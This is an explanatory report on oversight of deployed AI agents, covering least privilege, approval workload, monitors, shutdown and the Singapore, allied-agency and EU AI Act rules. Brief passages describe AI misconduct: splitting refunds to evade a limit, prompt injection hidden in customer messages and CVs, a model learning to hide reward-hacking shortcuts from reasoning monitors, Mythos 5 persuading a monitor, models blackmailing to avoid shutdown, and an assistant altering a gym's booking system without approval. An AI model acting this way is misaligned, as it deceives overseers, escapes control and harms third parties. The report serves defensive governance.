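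Later work supports two additions to the 2023 advice. Rabanser and colleagues' research on consistency suggests running each test case several times, since an agent that handles a refund correctly in only four of five runs is not ready to handle refunds alone. The shop should also repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide for companies that build agents with its products, lists a single review before launch as a common mistake, because problems often appear only after people start using the agent.

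### Least privilege and approval

Shavit and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for actions that are too important to delegate, or blocking those actions entirely. The shop's 200-dollar rule is an example. If the payment tool rejects larger refunds without an employee's approval, the limit holds whatever the model does. A rule that appears only in the agent's written instructions is weaker, because the model may misread it or a customer's message may cause the model to ignore it. Microsoft lists controls that exist only as guidance among the most common weaknesses in how companies manage agents.

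Under least privilege, the refund agent could read the order in question but not the whole customer database. It could send money only to the card that paid for the order, and it would lose access to the order when the case closed. A prompt injection could still cause a wrong refund, but it couldn't send the money to the attacker or copy other customers' addresses.

Longer tasks make least privilege harder to maintain. An agent that works on a project for a week may need access to a dozen systems. Granting it all on the first day is easier, but granting it for each stage and revoking it when that stage ends is safer. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a person has reviewed their work and authorised them to continue.

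An agent can get around a badly designed limit without intending to cheat. If it has to refund 300 dollars, it might pay 150 dollars twice because each payment is below the limit. The payment tool should therefore apply the limit to the total for each order. Shavit and colleagues give a harder case, in which an agent that may not take an action emails a person and persuades them to take it. If the refund agent can ask the warehouse to send a free replacement, those requests need a limit too, because a replacement is worth as much as a refund.

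### The review load for a thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and a person can check an action in ten seconds. Checking every action would take 1,389 hours a day. The company could instead check only irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The last row uses a higher share, closer to that of an agent that mostly pays and emails customers.

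| What people check | Checks a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 500,000 | 1,389 hours, or about 174 full-time reviewers |
| Irreversible actions, at 0.8% | 4,000 | About 11 hours |
| Irreversible actions, at 25% | 125,000 | 347 hours, or about 43 full-time reviewers |

Two people splitting the eleven hours of checks would each make about 2,000 decisions a day. At that volume, the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts would be hard to avoid. Ten seconds is also too short to compare a refund with the order and delivery record. If each check took two minutes, reviewing the 4,000 irreversible actions would take about 17 people.

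A person or an automatic filter also has to pick out the irreversible actions. If a filter misses 5% of them, 200 a day go through without review. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, reviewers get nearly 5,000 extra cases a day, which more than doubles their work. Tuning the filter to miss fewer irreversible actions would usually produce more false alarms.

If 1% of irreversible actions are mistakes, about two of the 200 unseen actions would do damage on an average day. An attacker who learned what the filter misses could cause many more, so limits in the tools matter. With a 200-dollar limit on each payment, 200 unseen payments can cost at most 40,000 dollars a day, and a 50-dollar limit would reduce that to 10,000. If agents' work grew 4.5-fold by 2031, as on the middle adoption curve, the filter would miss 900 irreversible actions a day unless it improved.

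The calculation supports using approval more narrowly than the 2023 paper might suggest. People should have to approve only the few actions that are both costly and hard to undo, and should review a random sample of the rest. Shavit and colleagues raise the idea of a minimum review time to prevent rubber-stamping. The company can also test reviewers' attention directly by planting known mistakes among the real cases and counting how many they catch.

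### Defaults when a request is unclear

Nobody tells an agent everything it needs to know, so Shavit and colleagues want developers to give it sensible assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". When in doubt, the agent should choose the least disruptive action that still achieves its goal, or ask.

The refund agent shows how a reasonable default can go wrong in a new setting. It spends the shop's money on behalf of a customer who may be entitled to it, so a preference for not spending would lead it to refuse valid claims, and a preference for pleasing whoever is writing would lead it to pay invalid ones. A better default for an unclear case is to hold it, tell the customer when to expect an answer and pass it to an employee. A short delay does little harm, while a wrong payment may be impossible to recover and a wrongly refused customer may give up.

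If 1,000 agents each ask two questions a day and an employee needs three minutes to answer each, the answers take 100 hours a day. Employees therefore need to turn repeated questions into written policy. But one bad rule about gift cards then affects every later gift-card refund, so the shop should test new rules on old cases first.

An agent on a task that lasts days will often have a question when nobody is available to answer it. It can write down its assumption, continue with parts of the task that don't depend on it, and wait for an answer before taking any irreversible step. Stopping all work at the first doubt would leave it idle overnight, and guessing may ruin the work that follows.

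### A record that the agent doesn't write

Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of everything an agent has done. Reading the ledger afterwards takes less time than approving each action in advance, but this suits only actions that people can still reverse. For each refund, the shop's ledger would show the order, the delivery record, the amount and any approval. The software that runs the tools should write these entries so that the model can't leave any out.

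A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do next, can explain why it acted. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that a second model can detect cheating on coding tasks far better when it reads this reasoning than when it sees only actions and outputs. But developers can make this evidence less reliable by training a model to make its reasoning look good.

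Google found that a small training run had accidentally penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

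If the 26% increase applied to the number of shortcuts, 100 initial shortcuts would have become 126, and the number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of cheating and might have concluded that the model had improved.

In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

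The length of the reasoning is another problem. Shavit and colleagues already expected agents to produce more than a user could follow, and an agent that runs for days certainly will. Asking the agent for a summary afterwards doesn't solve this, since models tend to invent plausible justifications. The shop can still use the reasoning as a lead when it investigates a mistake, and it can ask its developer whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself.

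### Monitors that fail along with the agent

The fifth practice is to have another AI system review the agent's actions, because nobody can read every ledger. At the shop, the monitor would check each proposed refund against the order and the policy before any money was sent.

Shavit and colleagues worried that using the same model as both agent and monitor could double the computing bill, and that competition might push deployers to use a cheaper monitor or none. Baker and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that OpenAI's older GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini. But this doesn't show that a small, cheap model could monitor the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable than o3-mini.

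A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the agent. If a customer's message contains a prompt injection, a monitor that reads the message may follow it too. Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors. Ordinary code can compare the amount and card number with the order, and text in a message can't make it skip the comparison. An AI monitor is more useful for judgments that code can't make, such as whether a photograph shows a broken kettle.

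How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of the 4,000 irreversible actions in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only about ten times a day. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing and 200 are still missed. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions are likely to be closer to the second case.

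As agents multiply, some problems become visible only when many runs are reviewed together. Forty agents might each send a 45-dollar refund to the same household within an hour, and each refund might look reasonable on its own. A monitor that reviews one conversation at a time would approve all forty, so the shop also needs totals by customer, address and card. Long tasks require a similar check over time, since a series of normal steps can add up to an action nobody authorised. Both checks require the shop to keep more data about customers, and Shavit and colleagues warn that such records create privacy risks and can make users censor themselves.

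### What an agent identifier can show

If an agent harms someone outside the company, the victim needs to know whom to contact. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that can be traced to whoever is responsible for it.

Chan and colleagues develop the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and make information about the instance available to anyone who deals with it. They compare this to an aircraft identifier, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from the others and also leads to information about 747s in general. The information could include safety certificates, past incidents and a contact for shutting the system down. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues add ways to tie an agent to the legal identity of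 a person or company.

Suppose a customer's shopping agent writes to the shop about a broken kettle. The shop could use the agent's identifier to find out which company runs it and confirm that it acts for a verified person. The shop's own agent would also have an identifier, which would appear in the payment records so that an employee could trace a wrong refund to a particular run. If that agent started others to help it, each would need its own identifier and a link to the agent that created it. Otherwise the records might show only that "customer service" made the payment.

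An identifier doesn't show that an agent is acting correctly, or even that it is doing what its user wants. A shopping agent that has obeyed a prompt injection still has a valid identifier. A certificate may describe a version of the agent that the deployer has since changed. People who use agents for fraud will try to steal identifiers or do without them.

Identifiers also help only if someone notices the agent. Services Australia could have used an identifier to find out whom to call about the Medicare break-in, but the agency didn't know the break-in had happened. Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but let businesses require them for payments and private data. At the shop, anyone's agent could check a price anonymously but would have to identify itself to claim a refund.

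Microsoft recommends that companies keep a central registry of their agents, with a named owner for each, because audits and incident responses are otherwise slow.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Shavit and colleagues regard the ability to turn an agent off as a crude but essential backstop. They want users to be able to stop the whole agent or only one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to payments.

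Shutting an agent down at the wrong moment can do damage. In OpenAI's example, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when the user shuts it down. OpenAI suggests that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the meeting may not happen.

If an employee or another agent takes over a case after the shop's agent has paid a refund but before it has marked the order as refunded, they could pay the refund again. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a reference number before payment and having the payment system reject any number it has already used. Whoever takes over can also use the number to check whether the refund has been paid.

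Stopping becomes harder when agents depend on one another. Suppose a second agent at the shop confirms that returned goods have reached the warehouse. If the shop turns it off, the refund agent may take its silence to mean that nothing arrived, and refuse valid claims. A safer sequence for stopping the refund agent and everything connected to it is:

1. Withdraw the agents' access to payments and other irreversible actions.
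2. Stop them from accepting new cases.
3. Tell the agents that are waiting for an answer that none will come, so that they hold their cases.
4. Finish or reverse the steps already in progress, using ordinary software or an employee.
5. Shut down the agents, including any they have started, and give employees a list of open cases.

The first step has to work without the model's cooperation. Lynch and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, but a shop that can cancel the agent's access to the payment system doesn't need to know how its model would behave in such a scenario. The shop can also set an automatic cut-off, for example when refunds in an hour reach three times the usual total. Shavit and colleagues compare such triggers to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a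 stock market falls sharply.

Stopping an agent is practical only if its work can wait or someone else can do it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time and which keeps a few employees to handle those failures. If all the chatbots fail at once, loan approvals stop. If the shop's agent settles 1,000 refunds a day and an employee needs five minutes for each, replacing it takes 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten people. Refunds can usually wait until the next morning, but approvals for urgent medical treatment can't. A company should decide in advance which cases people will handle first, and practise a shutdown while enough employees still know the work.

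### Three positions on how much autonomy to allow

A company that follows all seven practices still has to decide how far an agent may act alone. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. They accept less autonomous agents, so the refund agent could settle cases within fixed limits but couldn't write itself a new payment tool.

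This position depends on effective human control, but a person with the power to refuse is sometimes a poor safeguard. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automatic classifier stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of a refund has nothing else to check it against, whereas the people in 1980 could consult other warning systems.

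In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. A company with many agents has to accept some version of this because its employees can't review everything. But people have to notice a problem before they can intervene. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most hidden defects, and Anthropic took months to notice some of its models' break-ins. An agent can issue a refund in seconds, so the money may be gone by the time an employee objects. Anthropic's approach works much better for output that people can inspect and undo, such as a draft or a code change.

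Microsoft would build the priority of human control into the model. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes its guiding idea that "people matter more than AI". The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A refund agent that followed the code would report that it couldn't pay a 300-dollar refund, rather than get around a payment limit by paying 150 dollars twice.

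A model may not follow a written ranking under pressure. Mythos 5 identified publishing its package on the real internet as wrong, then produced a reason to do it. Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when it published the draft, and it plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so nobody knows how well the approach works. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the others it hosts. The code therefore doesn't protect a shop that rents another developer's model through Microsoft.

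The three positions conflict more over agents that can extend their own powers than over the refund agent. Mitchell and colleagues have the better case on those agents today, because every safeguard described here assumes that the agent can't change its own limits. When the limits are fixed, Anthropic's approach reserves people's attention for the cases that need it. Microsoft's rule about failing a task is a good default in either case, as long as the payment tool would also block a model that broke the rule.

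### Widening autonomy in stages

A company can give an agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates, one type of action at a time. Microsoft recommends different controls for personal, departmental and critical agents, because uniform rules either restrict harmless agents unnecessarily or leave dangerous ones with too little supervision. The shop could divide its refunds the same way. The amounts below are only examples.

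| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up orders and propose a decision | Repeated success on invented orders, including hostile messages |
| 2 | Pay refunds of up to 50 dollars | 300 proposals of this kind, checked in full, with no serious mistake |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to 200 dollars | 3,000 proposals between 50 and 200 dollars, checked in full, with no serious mistake |

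An agent that makes serious mistakes at a rate e has a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ of getting through n independent cases without one. At a rate of 1%, the probability of 300 cases without a serious mistake is about 5%, so such a run is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake. If testing finds one, supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 cases in total instead of 300.

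For small refunds, a 1% error rate may be good enough. Ten mistakes in 1,000 refunds of 45 dollars would cost 450 dollars, while checking every refund for two minutes would take 33 hours. But this calculation covers only the shop's losses. When the agent rejects a valid claim, the customer bears the cost, so employees should keep making the final decision on refusals at every stage.

The evidence applies only to cases like those in the sample. Three hundred good decisions on broken kettles are weak evidence of how the agent will handle gift cards, and they can't be used to predict what an attacker will try next. Some limits should therefore stay in place at every stage. The agent can pay refunds only to the original card and never for more than the order cost. A daily cap applies to its total refunds, and refunds above 200 dollars still need an employee. The agent can't change its permissions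 or its ledger, and employees can always stop it.

Some events, such as an attempt to get around a limit or a false statement to a customer or employee, should return the agent to stage 1 immediately. It should stay there until someone has found the cause and tested the fix. If a random sample of finished refunds suggests that mistakes have risen above the accepted rate, the shop can move the agent back one stage for the affected type of refund. The shop should take a new sample whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, because the old sample measured the agent before the change.

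The shop should also let the agent do less on its own if employees fall behind on the samples or stop catching the mistakes the shop has planted, because the shop then no longer knows the agent's error rate. The restriction should last until supervision recovers, even if no customer has complained.

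## Public rules for deployers: Singapore, allied security agencies and the European Union

The shop can ignore OpenAI's seven practices because they are only one company's advice. Governments now also publish guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and the European Union has made some duties law.

Suppose a company hires for offices in Singapore, Sydney and Dublin, and an agent screens the 10,000 applications it gets each year. The agent scores each application against the job description, books interviews with the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants and emails rejections to the other 9,000. Its mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong refund, because a customer notices when money doesn't arrive, but a qualified applicant whom the agent rejects gets the same email as the other rejected applicants.

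### Singapore's four-part framework

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first edition of the country's framework for AI agents on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current edition, version 1.5, is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government's media and technology agency. IMDA published it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies and updated it in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

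IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The agent's action space and whether its actions can be reversed affect how bad a failure would be. An agent that can only read applications can do less damage than one that can also send email. A mistaken interview booking is easy to cancel, but a wrongly rejected applicant may have taken another job before anyone notices the error. Autonomy affects how likely a failure is, because an agent that plans its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed checklist.

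The framework has four parts, which would apply to the hiring agent as follows:

1. **Bound the risks in advance.** The company decides whether an agent suits the task at all, then limits its tools and data. IMDA prefers limits in software to written instructions, so the email tool should refuse to send a rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved.
2. **Make people meaningfully accountable.** The company names who approves which actions, settles the vendor's obligations by contract and checks that reviewers still pay attention.
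3. **Apply technical controls.** It tests the whole process before launch, starts with a few vacancies and monitors the agent afterwards.
4. **Enable responsible users.** It tells applicants that they are dealing with an agent and gives them a human contact. Recruiters learn how the agent tends to fail, and keep screening some applications themselves so that they don't lose the skill.

Two of IMDA's case studies concern recruitment. X0PA, which sells hiring software, keeps a person in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to watch for applicants with unusual careers, whom its agents may misjudge. Workday tells users that its Recruiter Agent can't make hiring decisions. Unlike either company's agents, the agent in the example rejects people on its own. But a human checkpoint at shortlisting may protect applicants less than it seems to, because a recruiter can approve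 a list of 1,000 names without opening any of the other 9,000 applications.

A third case study describes a better method. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%. A deployer could use the same three criteria to divide up the hiring agent's work.

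| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Book an interview | Easy to correct | Act alone, with regular audits |
| Reject an applicant who lacks a required licence | Serious, but a recruiter can check one document | Propose the rejection for approval |
| Reject an applicant as a poor fit | Serious and hard to check | Summarise the application and leave the decision to a recruiter |
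| Change the hiring criteria | Affects every later applicant | Nothing |

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate doesn't prove carelessness, just as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't, so the company could also plant a few clearly qualified applicants among the proposed rejections.

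### Five risks identified by the security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) came out on 1 May. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it jointly with the National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. It is mainly about attacks and malfunctions rather than fairness to applicants. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

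| Risk | How it could arise in hiring | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can open every employee's file, so an attacker who takes it over can too | Give it the least access it needs, and use short-lived credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent can still send email after a recruiter withdraws its access | Check permissions at every request and keep agents with different jobs apart |
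| Behaviour | Told to clear the backlog by Friday, the agent rejects applications it hasn't read | Require human approval for high-impact actions, and compare the agent's current goal with the approved one |
| Structure | One agent misreads a foreign degree, and the agents that rank and reject applicants rely on its mistake | Validate what agents pass to each other and contain failures |
| Accountability | Several agents contributed to a rejection, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Keep unified logs that the agents can't alter, and assign responsibility for errors |

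The behaviour category also includes attacks through what the agent reads. For example, an applicant could hide a prompt injection in a CV as white text on a white page, telling the agent to give the application the top score.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Hiring involves personal data and people's livelihoods, so on a literal reading the Sydney office shouldn't use the agent to screen applicants at all. Singapore's framework, by contrast, presents recruitment agents as examples of good practice.

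The agencies' advice is less strict elsewhere. For high-stakes actions, they recommend human approval and agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding in stages. The restriction therefore makes most sense as a starting point. The Sydney office could let the agent book interviews now, but not reject applicants until the office has evidence that the controls work.

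An incident in August shows why rejections deserve more caution. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user got what they had asked for, but somebody who had never used the agent was harmed. Job applicants are in the same position as that customer, because the agent's mistakes harm them while the recruiter who supervises it sees a full interview schedule.

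### When the AI Act makes the agent high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use, regardless of how autonomous they are. Its list of high-risk uses includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). The list covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't remove the Dublin office's agent from this category. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even one made by a human. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft similarly, saying that human involvement is a condition for complying with the high-risk rules and can't be used to avoid them.

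The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating their likely performance at work. An agent that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them.

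The European Commission's guidelines, presented on 19 May, are still a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they have no formal timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### What the Dublin office would have to do

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

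The provider has the heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves, so a hiring agent can reach the market before any outside body has examined it.

If the Dublin office buys the agent from a vendor, it has the deployer's duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises:

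- It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people, who also need the authority to intervene.
- It must monitor the agent and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that the agent is involved in decisions about them. If it also used the system on its own staff, it would have to inform them and their representatives.

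IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that a company needs more than an organisational chart to prove that it oversees an agent. The company needs to be able to show who reviews the agent's work, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the agent behaved abnormally.

Six months of logs may also be too little. Applicants in Ireland normally have six months to bring a discrimination complaint and can get up to 12 if they have a good reason for the delay. If the Dublin office deleted its logs after six months, it could lose evidence that either side would need.

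Oversight can use up most of the time the agent saves. If an agent rejects 9,000 of 10,000 job applications, reading the rejected ones for two minutes each takes a person 300 hours, while screening all 10,000 that way takes 333. The AI Act doesn't require a person to check each rejection, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer. With limited exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

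In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an applicant's score, so having a recruiter approve the agent's rejections without reading the applications may not satisfy the GDPR. The company could save time more safely by having the agent summarise applications, so that a recruiter needs less than two minutes for each. The recruiter would still depend on the summary being accurate.

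### A postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

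At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' time horizon would grow about 22-fold in the 16 months between the two dates. Companies may therefore choose and deploy much more capable hiring agents before the duties covering those agents apply.

A system that is already on the market or in service before December 2027 comes under the EU's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to put off major improvements, including ones that would make the agent safer. But vendors usually update agents often, so many agents may lose the exemption quickly.

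The Dublin office still has to comply with the GDPR and discrimination law. The AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets the ban as covering job interviews. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original requirement to ensure it.

The amending law also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. Without such data, the Dublin office would find it hard to tell whether its agent rejects equally qualified applicants from one group more often.

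### What product liability adds

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody was negligent. The 1985 directive left unclear whether it covered software supplied without a physical product. The revised directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

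A developer that controls updates can now be liable after the sale for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. These powers matter for agents because outsiders rarely have the records needed to explain what an agent did.

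The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If a defect made a home assistant wipe a family's photographs, the family could claim against the developer for the cost of recovering them.

A rejected applicant usually couldn't claim under the directive, because the main loss is a salary, and purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The employer couldn't either if the agent deleted its hiring records, because only individuals can claim and professional data isn't covered.

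The applicant would have to bring a discrimination case, normally against the employer, who might then try to recover any compensation from the vendor under their contract. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but someone who has only a rejection email has few facts to present. A separate AI liability directive would have made it easier to get evidence and prove fault, but the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025.

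### What happens when the agent changes

The four sets of rules differ in their legal force and in whom they address. They also treat changes after the initial assessment differently.

| Rules | Binding? | Who must act | If the agent's tools or tasks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Mainly deployers, including those that buy agents from vendors | Review the change, more thoroughly if it is riskier |
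| Allied security guidance | No | Developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents | Check permissions continuously and compare current goals with approved ones |
| AI Act | Yes, for recruitment from December 2027 | Providers and deployers | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes one becomes the provider |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Manufacturers, including software developers | A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer |

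The AI Act also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, the companies at which Amodei's proposals for US law are aimed.

If the vendor replaces the model inside the hiring agent, IMDA counts the update as a material change that may need a full review. The AI Act treats it as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A vendor could plan for routine model updates in the original assessment to avoid a new one each time. This is practical, but the vendor would have to predict how models it has never seen will behave.

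The employer could become the provider if it adds a tool that searches applicants' social media, because the vendor may never have assessed the agent with such a tool. Using the agent to decide which employees to dismiss would be a clearer case, because that changes the agent's purpose.

The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour changes although nobody has changed the system. Suppose the agent has always had a web browser, which it uses to check that applicants' universities exist, and one day it also starts reading applicants' social media. The security agencies' advice deals with this best, because a company following it would be monitoring the agent's behaviour and could block those sites. IMDA's review triggers include anomalous behaviour, so this would also prompt a review if someone noticed it. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification fits poorly because it refers to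 a change to the system, and here only the behaviour has changed. The employer's duty to monitor the agent would still apply.

### One agent with many purposes

All of these rules are easiest to apply to an agent with a fixed purpose and one company in charge of it, but many agents have neither. A general office agent may draft a contract and then screen CVs because a manager typed a different request. It may run on one company's model and another's platform, call tools from several more and exchange messages with an applicant's own agent. If it rejects an applicant unfairly, each company can blame another, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of the unwanted plane ticket.

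This objection is weaker where it concerns a single deployer. The AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties that apply at the same time, so one company's failure doesn't excuse the other. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, toolmakers, system providers, deployers and users, and advises companies to settle their obligations by contract. If a vendor reveals too little about its agent, the deployer should limit what the agent can do or choose a different one. A small employer may be unable to negotiate better terms with a large vendor, but it can still decide not to use the agent for hiring.

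The objection about purpose is harder to answer. The AI Act is somewhat flexible, since its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, and its definition of foreseeable misuse covers interaction with other AI systems. A deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. So if a manager tells the office agent to go through 200 CVs and reject the weak ones, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. This makes the company that chose the use responsible for it, but the company may not know it has made such a choice. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft specifically addresses agentic systems, so the final version could make this clearer.

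Companies can also make the assumption of a fixed purpose true where it matters most. The employer could block the office agent from the applicant database and use a separate agent for hiring, with its own identity, tools and logs. The company could then assess the hiring agent's purpose, and a regulator could inspect its records. Separate agents are somewhat less convenient than one general agent, and they won't stop a manager from pasting CVs into a chat window. The employer also needs a rule against this that staff know about, and a way to notice when they break it.
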